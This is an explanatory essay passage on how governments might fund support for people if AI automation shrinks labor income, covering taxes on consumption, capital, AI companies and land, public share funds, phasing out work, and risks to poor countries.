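Governments in rich countries raise most of their revenue by taxing labor income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that this source could shrink just when more people need help. The think tank ITIF (2026) disagrees. It calculates that American tax revenue would fall only if labor's share of income dropped from 57 percent to about 52 percent in a single year, and that growth would make up the loss a year later. Labor's share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

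The 2026 scenarios partly support ITIF, since total labor income does not fall in any of them. However, slow change in the past is weak evidence of what would happen if machines could do every job. Governments would then have to tax something other than labor income.

A consumption tax also reaches people who live on profits. Alex Tabarrok proposes cutting taxes on wages and raising taxes on consumption. If workers receive 45 percent of income and do 45 percent of the spending, each dollar of tax shifted from wages to consumption saves them a dollar and costs them 45 cents, leaving them 55 cents better off. But a wage tax cut does not help people who have no wages, and higher prices would hurt them unless they also received payments.

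**Capital.** In the extreme scenario, capital receives 55 percent of GDP in 2030. Paying every American an amount equal to the poverty line for a single person would take about a fifth of that, before allowing for wear on buildings and equipment. The main risk of taxing capital is that investors would build less or move abroad. Wages in the model are much lower when capital is scarce, so a heavy tax could hurt the people it is meant to help while they still depend on wages. This risk matters less once most people live on payments instead, although lower investment would still reduce the revenue available for those payments.

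A tax could apply only to AI companies or to the compute they use. According to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that sharing the gains will involve taxes on people like him and perhaps on AI companies specifically. In that paper's model, a tax on AI use would slow adoption and leave less output to share. Data centers can also move to another country more easily than shops or houses.

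Profits from AI would have to be enormous to pay for a basic income by themselves. *An AI capability threshold for funding a UBI* finds that raising the public's share of these profits from about 15 percent to 33 percent would cut the required level of AI capability roughly in half. Those shares are similar to what the United States and Scandinavian countries now collect from corporate profits. A basic income at the American poverty line would take $5.3 trillion. Raising that much from a 15 percent share would require $35 trillion in AI profits, more than the country's current output, compared with $16 trillion at 33 percent.

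**Land.** Korinek and Juelfs favor taxing resources such as land because the tax does not reduce their supply. A land tax would be especially suitable if Barnett is right that scarce resources will push wages down, since the owners of those resources would then collect much of the gain. In the earlier example of a land economy with 2,400 machines, landowners received 250 units of rent a day, and the 100 people needed 20 units a day in total to live. An 8 percent tax on rent would have fed everyone. Owners of natural resources receive a much smaller share of income in real economies, so a land tax could not raise nearly as much today.

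**Public funds.** A government could own part of the economy instead of taxing it. Korinek and Juelfs describe a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to make large companies give shares to a fund that would pay every citizen a yearly dividend. Payments would rise automatically if AI made these companies more profitable. But a fund that paid out 4 percent of its value each year would need about $130 trillion, more than four times the country's annual output, to pay every American a poverty-line income. The government would have to start the fund long before people needed it or take a large part of the stock market at once.

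Few families own enough shares to live on. Korinek and Juelfs cite a 2019 survey in which 47 percent of American families owned no shares, even through a pension plan. Only 15 percent held shares directly, and their median holding was about $25,000. At a 5 percent return, a holding of that size yields $3.42 a day for the whole family.

Ownership could also become more unequal over time. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the rich save more than the poor and can earn higher returns. In the past, one limit on this was that extra tools were of little use without extra workers. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, capital can keep growing without making workers scarce. People who rely on wages would therefore need to buy shares while they still earn enough to save.

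### Who should stop working first?

If machines can support everyone, a society must decide who keeps working. Korinek and Juelfs consider a planner who cares equally about each person's well-being and can distribute work and income freely. This planner would give everyone the same income and phase out work, starting with the least productive people.

The reasoning uses comparative advantage. Suppose Ana can produce $200 worth of goods in a day and Ben can produce $20, and both value a day off at $50. If Ana takes the day off, society gives up $200 of goods for $50 of leisure, whereas it gives up only $20 of goods if Ben does. So Ana should work and Ben should not, even though Ben would choose to work if he had no other income.

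As society becomes richer, additional goods matter less to people, and a day off becomes worth more in comparison. Once a day off is worth more than $200, Ana should stop working too. Korinek and Juelfs call the point at which nobody has to work "full unemployment".

While Ana works and Ben does not, Ben is better off, because they have the same income and he has more free time. This is the opposite of the English workhouse, which aimed to make life without work worse than the worst job. But if Ana gets the same income whether or not she works, she has no financial reason to keep working. A real government that still needed her work would have to let her keep some of what she earns, so it could not achieve complete equality.

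Enjoyment of work matters as well as productivity. Suppose a man earns $100 a day in a job he dislikes and would be equally happy with $70 and no job. If a machine can do the work for $20, his employer saves $80, enough to pay him $70 with $10 left over. A woman who loves the same job might need $130 to give it up, more than the $80 saved, so she should keep it. The planner would never phase out the work of people who enjoy it enough, even if they produced nothing of value to anyone else.

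Korinek and Juelfs suspect that more people resemble the man. They cite a Gallup survey in which about 85 percent of employees worldwide and 65 percent in the United States did not feel engaged at work. The survey is weak evidence, since someone can be bored by a job and still miss the companionship and routine after losing it.

Losing a job often harms people's health, their families and their children's education, but retirement makes people happier on average. Korinek and Juelfs think the difference comes partly from customs and the belief that retired people have earned their rest. If so, a society could learn to treat life without work more like retirement, though this might take a generation.

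They therefore oppose making benefits conditional on work, unless the work helps other people in ways that wages do not reflect or people underestimate their own need for work. They accept that targeted benefits are a better use of money today. If most people needed support, however, checking who qualified would achieve little, and a payment to everyone would avoid the stigma of targeted benefits and the difficulty of measuring income from capital.

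Payments without a work requirement can also raise wages, because some people choose to work less and employers must pay the rest more. This effect would largely disappear once machines could replace everyone at a steady cost.

### Countries that own little AI

Support may be needed much sooner in poor countries, where wages are already much closer to subsistence. An American earning average pay could lose 90 percent of it and still earn six times the World Bank's poverty line. A textile worker earning $3.30 a day would fall below that line after losing 10 percent.

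In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) show how this could happen even if no machine enters the country. In their model, a poor country has only labor, which it uses to make simple goods for export. Rich countries combine these goods with capital. When a new technology lets them use more capital and less labor, the price of the exports falls.

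For example, suppose the world has 2 units of capital per worker and labor receives two-thirds of income. If a new technology cuts labor's share to half, their formula implies that world output rises by 12 percent while wages fall by 16 percent. The country that owns only labor loses 16 percent of its income, and the textile worker's pay drops from $3.30 to $2.78.

The result depends on how much capital the world has. With 20 units of capital per worker, the same technology raises wages by 24 percent, because labor is scarce enough to benefit from the extra output. Investment could therefore eventually reverse the fall in wages. But Korinek and Stiglitz also find that wages can stay lower permanently if production needs scarce natural resources.

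Countries that export those resources could still be at risk. AI might help factories use less oil or metal, which would lower the income that some exporters rely on to buy food.

Low pay gives poor countries some protection from automation, because a machine that costs less than an American worker may cost more than a local worker. It protects local services such as hairdressing better than exports, because shirts from a Bangladeshi factory have to compete with shirts from automated factories anywhere in the world.

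Many of these countries already have too few good jobs. According to an article from the Center for Global Development, a global poverty research group, 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next decade, but only about 420 million can expect to find a job. Factories used to hire many such workers but now need fewer, and AI is beginning to take over the call center and office work that might have replaced factory jobs.

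AI can also help these workers. The article cites a study of 5,179 customer service agents, most of them outside the United States. An AI assistant helped the agents resolve 14 percent more problems, and helped the least experienced resolve 34 percent more. According to the article, such gains are likely to go mainly to people with formal jobs.

Up to 80 percent of workers in most developing countries have informal jobs, without benefits or severance pay. Where governments fund benefits through a charge on formal jobs, employers have a reason to hire informally. The Center for Global Development article recommends paying for health care, pensions and unemployment support from general taxes instead. Brazil's Bolsa Família program shows that cash payments funded this way can reach informal workers on a large scale.

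General taxes can only redistribute what a country has. In a country that produces $1,500 per person a year, giving everyone $3 a day would take 73 percent of output. If AI lowered the price of that country's exports, the government would have less to tax and more people to support, while the profits from AI went to companies in the United States or China.

Within a country, a government can tax people who gain from automation and pay those who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens. Rich countries have accepted a nonbinding United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but in 2024 they gave about 0.3 percent. Even if governments agreed to support their own people, which is uncertain, they would have no legal duty to support anyone abroad.

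Migration gives some people a claim on a richer economy. Germany issued around 200,000 work visas in the first year after it relaxed its rules in 2023–24. But Japan has admitted only a few thousand nurses and care workers from the Philippines, Indonesia and Vietnam since 2008, partly because they have to pass licensing exams in Japanese. Migrating for work also depends on rich countries still needing human workers.

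Korinek and Stiglitz propose international tax rules that would let each country tax digital companies on what they sell within its borders, wherever the companies are based. Poor countries could then collect some revenue from foreign AI without relying on aid. But the tax would raise the least money in the places that need it most, because people close to subsistence buy very little AI.
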